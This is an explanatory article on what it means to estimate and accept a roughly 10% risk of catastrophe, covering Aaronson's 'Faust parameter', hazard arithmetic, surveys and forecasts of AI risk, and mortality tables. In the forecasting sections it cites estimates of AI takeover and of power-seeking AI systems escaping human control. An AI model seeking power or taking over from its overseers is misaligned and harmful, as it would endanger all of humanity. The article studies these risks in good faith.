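# Accepting a 10% risk of catastrophe over several decades

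## What it means to put catastrophe at 10% and accept it

Some people put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe in the coming decades at about 10% and consider that risk acceptable. They may be thinking of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they often add that ageing will kill them within a few decades anyway. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, which could happen even if billions of people survived. The position combines a forecast with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the two are easy to confuse because both are expressed as percentages.

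In early 2023, some readers of Scott Aaronson's blog confused the risk of catastrophe he would accept with the risk he expected. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. In a February post, *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he put it so low. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never given such an estimate. He then gave a probability of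 around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

New evidence about AI systems could move that estimate to 1% or 20% without changing his threshold, which depends on how much he wants the answers and how bad he thinks the loss would be. A person needs to compare the two only when deciding whether to gamble, and if she follows her own numbers, she takes the gamble when her estimate is below her threshold. A commenter on the February post applied this test and found Aaronson's position inconsistent, because the commenter could not see how anyone might reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3, which is fifteen times Aaronson's threshold. Comparing an estimate with the threshold is the right way to challenge his position, even for someone who thinks 0.3 is far too high.

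By the same test, Aaronson is at the margin, since he estimated the risk at around 2% and would accept at most 2%. He still favoured proceeding with AI research, "with extreme caution". But his February threshold does not carry over to his March estimate, because the two gambles offered different benefits. In February, anyone who escaped the catastrophe was sure to gain knowledge. In March, he set his 2% for extinction beside a similar or even higher probability that the AI race would play a central part in saving humanity.

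### Personal probability

No one can count how often civilisations like this one have collapsed within thirty years of inventing a given technology. An estimate of catastrophe is therefore a personal probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly one person expects an event, given what she knows. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined this precisely in terms of bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. A person's probability for an event is 0.1 if she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 10p, a bet that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

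Prices of this kind have to be consistent with each other. If someone gives 6% to a nuclear catastrophe and 6% to a pandemic catastrophe, and treats the two as mutually exclusive, yet gives only 10% to one or the other happening, a bettor can exploit the mismatch. He buys from her the bet on "one or the other" for 10p and sells her the two separate bets for 6p each. He keeps 2p whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. Ramsey took such a guaranteed loss as a sign that her beliefs contradict each other. But passing this test doesn't show that an estimate of catastrophe is right, since a person at 1% and a person at 50% can both pass it.

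Catastrophe is also an awkward thing to bet on. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. His stake doesn't show how strongly he expected this, because he could never have spent the winnings. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person would regard as fair, whether or not she ever places the bet. Even then, she may have no single price. If the bet pays £1, she might buy it at 5p but refuse to sell it below 20p. Her probability is then a range from 5% to 20%, so she can't say whether the risk is above or below a 10% threshold.

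Aaronson acknowledges that his own figures are rough. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023) for the AXRP podcast, he said that after 25 years in quantum computing theory he still could not predict what his own small field would discover a few years ahead. He added that people who ask him for forecasts want a number and have no patience for the considerations behind it, though he occasionally accepts bets when he feels strongly. He had warned in the March post that any justification of his 2% might rest on other subjective probabilities, ending in "made-up numbers with no further justification".

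Ramsey also derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) from her preferences among options alone, and the American statistician Leonard Savage did likewise in 1954. The same apparatus yields a compact expression for the threshold. Give catastrophe a utility of 0, the world without the gamble a utility of 1, and the world after a successful gamble a utility of B. A person who maximises expected utility is indifferent when (1 − p) × B = 1, so the highest probability of catastrophe she will accept is

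p* = 1 − 1/B.

A Faust parameter of 0.02 corresponds to a B of about 1.02. On this scale, where catastrophe is 0 and the present course is 1, Aaronson rates the answers to humanity's greatest questions as an improvement of about 2%. A threshold of 10% needs a B of about 1.11. The threshold doesn't depend on a person's estimate of the actual risk, so a single choice is hard for others to interpret. Someone who backs a dangerous project may think the risk is 1% and tolerate 5%, or think it is 10% and tolerate 15%.

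### Event, horizon and conditions

A 10% estimate means little until the speaker specifies what is supposed to happen, by when, and under what assumptions. Aaronson's estimates varied widely with the wording. He wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, runaway climate change, ecological collapse or anything else, at far more than 2%. He also expected AI to have some causal part in any such catastrophe, because he thought it would be part of everything people do from this decade on. If asked about catastrophes that involve AI, he would therefore have given a figure close to his total for all causes. He gave 2% only for the narrower question of AI as a central cause of extinction. When Filan asked whether he saw AI involved in existential risk "anytime soon", he began by saying that it depends on what "soon" means.

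The choice of event matters especially to someone who reasons from her own mortality. If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, a 10% chance of it gives a randomly chosen person a 5% chance of dying in it. If she means existential catastrophe, her 10% may include futures in which she survives under a permanent tyranny, and she cannot compare those with ageing as if both were ways of dying.

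The conditions behind an estimate are easier to overlook. Suppose a forecaster thinks a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, and a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it arrives. Her overall estimate is 10%. A developer deciding whether to build the technology faces the 20% risk, because the 10% also takes into account futures in which nobody builds it. Most people who give an overall estimate also assume that others will keep trying to prevent the disaster, so their estimates cannot show that those efforts are unnecessary.

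### Ten per cent as a yearly risk

Totals over different horizons become comparable once one converts them to an annual hazard, the chance that the event happens within a year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard stays constant at h, the chance of getting through T years is exp(−hT), and the total risk is

P = 1 − exp(−hT), which gives h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

For a total of 10%, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, and dividing by the number of years gives the hazard. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, but at these sizes it differs from the chance of the event within one year only in the third significant figure.)

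| 10% spread over | Annual hazard | Average wait for the event | Total over 100 years at the same hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.53% | 190 years | 41% |
| 30 years | 0.35% | 285 years | 30% |
| 50 years | 0.21% | 475 years | 19% |

Earthquake engineers routinely work with a 10% chance over 50 years. The US Geological Survey's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calculates that ground shaking with a 10% probability of being exceeded in 50 years has a yearly chance of being exceeded of about 0.0021, or once every 476 years on average. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, from California's emergency services office, uses the same arithmetic for planners and gives a "500-year" event a 6% chance of occurring in 30 years, 10% in 50 and 18% in a century. The label misleads people who take it to mean that 500 years will pass without such an event. A "100-year" event has a 10% chance of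 occurring within a decade.

The last column matters for anyone who says she accepts a 10% risk without saying more. If she means 10% over twenty years and the hazard never falls afterwards, the same policy carries a 41% risk over a century. She may not care if she is concerned only with her own lifetime, but her grandchildren would be living in the later part of that century.

A steady hazard, with the same risk every year, is a reasonable first model for earthquakes and perhaps for accidental nuclear war. Aaronson's Faustian bargain is closer to the risky surgery to which the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligent AI, because the whole 10% risk falls on one day. Describing that gamble as 0.35% a year for thirty years gives the right total but misrepresents when the risk falls and whether people can reduce it along the way. Under the steady hazard, a catastrophe that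 happens within the thirty years comes on average almost fifteen years in, so its victims have had years of life that victims of the gamble would not get. After ten years of the steady hazard, people have faced only about a 3.5% risk and can use what they have learned to reduce the rest, which they cannot do once the gamble is under way. Survivors of the gamble, however, face no further risk from it unless they gamble again, while survivors of the steady hazard start the next thirty years at the same annual risk.

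Many real dangers lie between these shapes. The hazard from a new technology might be high for a few years and then decline slowly, or it might climb as more people gain access to the technology. A forecaster who gives only the total leaves out information needed to decide on timing or precautions.

### Acceptable compared with what, and for whom

Regulators used the term "acceptable risk" before it entered arguments about the end of civilisation. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, with Lichtenstein and colleagues, wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide to acceptable-risk decisions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Acceptable Risk* (1994), Fischhoff suggested that people might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk". In his account, people choose among courses of action that carry risks, rather than choosing the risks themselves. A driver who overtakes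 a slow car accepts a danger because she gets something for it. The same driver may put off her trip home until well after the bars have closed because the delay is a small inconvenience, and neither decision shows a level of risk that she finds acceptable in itself.

Someone who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe should therefore describe the alternative she is turning down. Suppose that the risk over thirty years would be 8% without a certain technology and 10% with it. Building it adds two percentage points, which the benefits have to justify. Now suppose that a slower programme would deliver nearly the same benefits five years later with a total risk of 5%. Compared with that programme, the fast one adds five points, which getting the benefits five years earlier has to justify. Pointing out how enormous the benefits are no longer helps, because both programmes bring them. Aaronson compared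 risks in this way in March 2023. Someone who already expects a dark century may welcome a technology that adds one danger if it has a good enough chance of removing others.

Economists often weigh risk against benefit using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut. If someone pays $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the implied value is $5 million. That figure describes trades involving risks of about that size and may not hold for a 10% risk, which is a thousand times larger.

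Who receives the benefits also matters. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across a society, and many of its users accept a project if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Fischhoff objected that the losers may never have heard of this principle, let alone agreed to it. He proposed a stricter one, under which a technology has an acceptable level of risk if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. His example is a chemical plant with two neighbours, whom a standard based only on the dose at the fence would treat alike. One is a middle-aged worker who chose a house near the gate because it was cheap and spared him the commute. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived next door.

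A global catastrophe puts everyone in the child's position with respect to other people's choices. It is a shared-fate risk, in which everyone dies or nobody does (or nearly so, if the catastrophe is less complete), so no one can take the gamble for herself alone. Aaronson's 2% is a sincere report of what he would accept, but it doesn't settle the matter for anyone else, because the catastrophe in his bargain would fall equally on people whose Faust parameter is zero. Taken at face value, Fischhoff's criterion would let any one of them block the bargain. However, he offered it as a starting point for a workable compromise, and few large technologies would survive it in its pure form.

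The child by the plant has not accepted anything, either. She lives with the risk because she can't escape it, so her continued presence isn't consent. As Fischhoff notes, Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the word "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off turns up. Much apparent acceptance of catastrophic risk may not meet even that standard. A woman who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance in her lifetime, but still goes to work and saves for a pension, has shown that she can live with the thought. Whether she accepts the risk depends on what she would do if she could reduce it with a modest sacrifice.

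Ageing is the extreme case of a risk that people bear without choosing it. Nearly everyone will die of ageing or the diseases it brings, but this is not evidence that they would accept a comparable risk that they could refuse. Ageing still belongs in the calculation, because a person who declines the gamble still faces it. How much weight it carries depends on whether the gamble, if it succeeds, would do anything about ageing. If it would not, her mortality means that she has less to lose, but it gives her no reason to take the gamble.

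## Forecasts and surveys that produce figures like 10%

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was speaking for himself, not the company, and later said that the risk from the models then available was low. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported.

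Similar figures come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments and a philosopher's table of threats to humanity. The figures refer to different events and cover periods from five years to a century, though some have no time limit.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known series of surveys, which began in 2016, comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to its *FAQ* on methods, the group writes to every researcher it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues, pays those who answer, and describes the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people, about 15% of those contacted. They asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly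 permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

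The median doubled in little more than a year, but opinion may have moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents change their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. These answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed a much smaller group of 103 researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

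Critics suspect that worried people are more likely to take part in these surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question among people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard. To check for this effect in its 2023 data, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, which makes it unlikely that people already preoccupied with the risk produced the overall result.

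Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The check on uninterested respondents doesn't address his objection, because people who have hardly considered a subject may be the most easily influenced by how a question is framed.

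A 2023 AI Impacts survey gives direct evidence that wording matters. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% for the general version but 10% for a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, although the second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. No respondent contradicted herself, since each saw only one version, but anyone who bet at odds based on both medians would be open to the kind of guaranteed loss that Ramsey described. The forecasts of AI progress in the 2024 round depend even more on wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098.

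### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get more considered answers. It recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects, along with "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-run events unusually well. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

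*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The relative gap was wider for catastrophe caused by AI, which experts put at 12% and superforecasters at about 2%.

Months of argument did little to close these gaps. About half of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been an unusual group. The institute later brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, whose estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. Learning the answer to one of the most informative short-term questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. They disagreed far less about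 the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time, such as a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing, which matters a great deal to someone deciding about the next thirty years.

The institute now runs a panel that forecasts AI progress and its effects in regular waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them about catastrophe, using the tournament's definition. Their answers, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how fast AI develops up to 2030. If AI can match or surpass the best people across mental and physical tasks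 by then, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If it remains a capable assistant, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

The 10% in this forecast therefore applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a one-in-three chance, and treats every other scenario as slow progress, would put the overall risk by 2100 at about 4.7%. The probability depends even more on how large an event must be to count. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

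The threshold for catastrophe also explains a much more alarming result from late 2025. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The examples of a catastrophic outcome included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far too small to threaten a civilisation.

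Even a careful panel's answers can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented some answers as the probability of a scenario, although the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say the scenario had happened. The institute corrected the text after readers objected. A forecaster who is 70% sure of an outcome might expect nearly everyone to recognise it if it happens, so the two answers can differ.

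### Toby Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. His reasoning for the AI figure was roughly that experts at the time gave about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, and he thought it quite possible that humanity would then lose control of its future. The 10% figure therefore implies a risk of about 20% if such AI arrives.

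The superforecasters of 2022 make a useful comparison, because they were estimating mass death and Ord was estimating the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 1% |
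| All causes | 17% | 9% |

The superforecasters rate nuclear war as the largest of the named dangers, while Ord rates it as a minor one. The two judgements are compatible, since a nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave survivors who rebuild. They do disagree about AI, because Ord's figure is about five times as high as theirs even though the event he estimates is in one respect harder to bring about.

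Ord said that his numbers were meant to give the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% for AI means a range from about 3% to 30%. He also allowed for the efforts he expected humanity to make against these dangers. His total of one in six over a century would come to about 5% over thirty years if the risk were constant, though few people who worry about AI think its risk is spread evenly.

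### One person's several numbers

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave estimates of AI risk that varied with the question. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with takeover accounting for 11 of those 20 percentage points. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within the same ten years. He warned that these were guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

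*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" ranging from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by the word. It gives only one figure for Christiano, 46%, but his 20% is the one to use for a comparison with death from ageing.

Christiano's estimates also assume that people try to prevent a takeover. In a discussion of the post, he put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody made that effort, compared with 15% in his actual forecast. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he was speaking of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

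Hinton's best-known figure is the 10–20% chance he gave in late 2024 of human extinction from AI within thirty years. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he made allowance for others who thought the risk was smaller. Both are honest answers, but the lower one takes other people's opinions into account. A survey that mixes the two kinds of answer therefore counts some opinions twice.

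Other insiders' estimates differ just as much in what they cover. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives extinction at least a 10% chance, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives it about 50%. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose makers admit its sample is unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving gave no time limit in the statement that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites. The same work cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

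The estimates closest to 10% look quite different once the event and the period stand beside them.

| Whose estimate | Event | Period or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 (median) | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No time limit | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median) | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
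| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Same death toll, any cause | By 2100 | 9% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | 10% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Ten years from powerful AI | 11% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

By Hubinger's estimate, a woman who expects to live another 25 years has at least a 10% chance of being killed by AI in the next ten years. The expert panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, even with rapid progress. If such a catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity, her overall risk of dying in one by 2050 would be about 0.5%, a twentieth of what Hubinger's figure implies.

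### How far anyone can test them

Weather forecasters can test their 10% forecasts by checking how often it rained on the hundreds of days for which they gave that number. Forecasts of global catastrophe have no such record, and if the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to check them. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% over thirty years, another puts it at 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. If thirty years pass safely, her trust in the first should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both expected survival. She could learn much more from thirty separate civilisations, because if the 10% figure were right, all thirty would survive only 4% of the time.

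Because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants in part for predicting other forecasters' answers. This encourages effort on distant questions, but it can also reward people for guessing the conventional answer.

Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions. In 2025 the institute compared some of the tournament's short-run predictions with events. Superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't show that the experts' estimates are right, because a catastrophe would require more than faster progress in mathematics.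 The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the short-run questions and views about long-run danger.

Very small probabilities are also hard to measure in surveys. In a survey of the public by the institute, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but about one in 15 million among another group who saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Some people who write 5% may mean little more than "unlikely". That can hardly explain the AI researchers' results as a whole, since a quarter of them gave 25% or more in the latest round, and someone who meant one in a million would not write 25%.

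Agreement between sources can also mislead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. A chatbot's answer of 10% is therefore probably not independent support for the experts' figure.

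### Whether unreliable numbers should guide decisions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such figures. They explain that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting how often similar events have happened or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroid impacts. For extinction by AI there is no suitable set of past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to use personal judgement, and nobody has shown that people judge rare, unprecedented events well. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that writing someone's intuition as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worth having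 across a wide range of estimates.

AI Impacts replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it, is already acting on a guess about the size of its benefits and harms, and the considered guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guess of whoever decides.

A decision to accept a risk implies less than a full forecast of it. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, the present course without catastrophe is worth 1, and a precaution would remove the whole risk but lower the value of the outcome to 0.99. A person who maximises expected utility and refuses the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Her refusal is consistent with an estimate of 0.9% or of one in a billion, and she may not need a more precise estimate to decide.

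How precise the estimates need to be depends on how much risk a person would accept. If she would accept at most a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from AI, nearly all the figures above are too high for her, and the differences between them hardly matter. If she would accept 10%, some of the figures are above her limit and others below it, and a change in the wording of a survey question could reverse her decision. People who find 10% acceptable therefore rely on the estimates far more heavily than people who would refuse a much smaller risk.

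### An average over very different worlds

Some forecasters try to improve on a bare guess by breaking the event into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in 2021. He asked, among other things, whether people would be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070, whether they would have strong incentives to do so, and whether systems that seek power would be hard to avoid. He gave each of six steps a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

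0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised his total to more than 10%.

A writer using the name Froolow argued in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) that multiplying a single probability for each step hides how unsure people are about those steps. He gathered a range of estimates for the steps, combined them at random, and looked at the spread of results. In most combinations at least one step was unlikely, so the product was small, but in a few every step was likely and the product was very large. His headline figure for the risk was about 1.6%, far below the usual estimates. He got this typical value by averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, and the ordinary average of the same results is several times higher.

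A simpler example shows why the two differ. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case building it carries a 48% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the risk is 0.5%. Her overall probability is

0.2 × 48% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 10%.

If she has to make a single, final decision today, she should use 10%, even though the geometric mean of the odds gives only 1.4% and the risk is just 0.5% in four worlds out of five. Among a hundred people in her position, with hard and easy worlds in those proportions, about ten would experience a catastrophe. Expected utility depends only on that total, so using 1.4% would make her underestimate the risk by a factor of seven.

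The same reasoning applies to surveys. If she thinks each researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey is equally likely to have the right figure, she should act on the mean of about 18% rather than the median of 10%. She may have good reason to discount the most extreme answers, but then she is relying on her own judgement of who is credible.

The spread does matter if she can wait. Suppose her threshold is exactly 10%, so she is indifferent between taking the gamble now and refusing it. If research could first show which world she is in, she would go ahead only if control turned out to be easy. Her total risk would fall from 10% to 0.4%, and she would still have an 80% chance of going ahead. On the scale used above, finding out first would be worth about 0.08, or 8% of the value of the present world, before subtracting any loss from delay. If the risk were known to be 10% in every world,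 the same research would be worth nothing.

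## Death and disaster records used for comparison

People who accept a 10% risk of catastrophe often compare it with the risk of death they already face. The risk of death is much better known, because statisticians count deaths every year. Geologists and historians also have long, though patchier, records of natural disasters, wars and plagues. These records help show how large a 10% risk is, but they don't settle whether it is acceptable.

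### Ordinary mortality with 10% added

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) applies the American death rates of 2024 at every age to 100,000 imaginary newborns. Of these, 97,329 reach the age of 35 and 84,133 reach 65. A 35-year-old's baseline chance of dying within thirty years is therefore 1 − 84,133/97,329, or 13.6%.

Now suppose she also faces a 10% risk, over the same thirty years, of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. If the catastrophe is independent of her health, she has to survive both dangers, so

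total risk = 1 − (baseline survival × 0.9).

Her combined risk of death is 1 − 0.864 × 0.9, or 22.2%. This is slightly less than the sum of the two risks because adding them would double-count the cases in which both would have killed her.

| Age now | Ordinary death within 10 years | Ordinary death within 30 years | Death within 30 years, with the catastrophe risk | Percentage points added | Added points as a share of the total |
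|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 14.7% | 9.5 | 64% |
| 35 | 2.1% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 8.6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 6.3 | 15% |
| 65 | 16.7% | 88.0% | 89.2% | 1.2 | 1% |

The same catastrophe risk nearly triples a 20-year-old's chance of dying within thirty years but hardly changes a 65-year-old's. The last two columns understate the danger to older people, because they count only those who would otherwise have lived to the end of the period. If the hazard is steady, the 65-year-old has about a 6.5% chance of dying in the catastrophe. She would lose years she would otherwise have lived, even though she would probably not have reached 95.

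Counting years of life avoids this problem. The average loss depends on whether the whole risk falls today or is spread evenly over thirty years and then stops.

| Age now | Average years left | Years lost if the whole 10% falls today | Years lost if it is spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 35 | 45.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 32.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 65 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

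The gamble shortens a 35-year-old's life by 4.6 years on average, slightly more than the 4.1-year gap in life expectancy between American women and men of that age. A 65-year-old loses fewer years, but the average loss is a tenth of remaining life at every age. When the risk is spread out over time, the fraction lost falls with age, from 7.6% at 20 to 4.0% at 65, because an older person is more likely to die of something else first.

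All these figures assume that the death rates of 2024 continue. Arias and colleagues describe their table as a snapshot, and American life expectancy rose by 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024. If death rates over the next thirty years averaged a third below those of 2024, the 35-year-old's baseline risk would fall from 13.6% to 9.3%. The catastrophe would then account for about half of her total risk instead of 39%.

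### When the risk comes sooner

The comparison is much starker for young people over a shorter period. In one online debate, a forecaster estimated that he had about a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within two years. His opponent pointed out that AI would then account for about 95% of his risk of death over those years. The forecaster thought the share was slightly higher, since he takes no drugs and seldom drives.

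The life table supports him if he is young. An American aged 25 has about a 0.19% chance of dying within two years, so if a catastrophe added a 10% risk, it would account for about 98% of the total. For someone in their early forties, the share is 95%. These percentages depend as much on how rarely young people die as on the catastrophe risk. A risk of only 0.2% over two years would double a 25-year-old's chance of dying.

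In 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain made a more detailed calculation of his own risk over thirty years. He used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) would arrive in each year. He assumed that its arrival would bring a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe, whatever the year. That figure is the product of the last five of the six steps in Carlsmith's report. For ordinary deaths he used British actuarial tables.

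The result was a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from ordinary causes, so AI made up 41% of the combined risk. He estimated that no single ordinary cause accounted for more than a quarter of ordinary deaths, so AI was his most likely cause of early death. He thought both of his AI inputs were too low. His own rough guesses were a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040.

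The assumption of constant death rates is especially problematic in this model because advanced AI might speed up medical research, which would lower ordinary death rates in exactly those futures where AI does not kill him. War or a severe pandemic could raise them instead. He conceded that extrapolating from today's tables was a poor method, but thought the results were still much more reliable than the figures for AI.

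Critics found larger problems in the AI half of the comparison. Carlsmith's 7.9% includes catastrophes that people could survive, so part of the 3.7% may not be a risk of death. The model also left out all non-AI catastrophes. One reader assumed a 0.39% yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a given person in Britain would die in it. Over thirty years, these assumptions imply a risk of about 5.7%, higher than the man's risk from all ordinary causes. The model's creator accepted the point and added a caveat.

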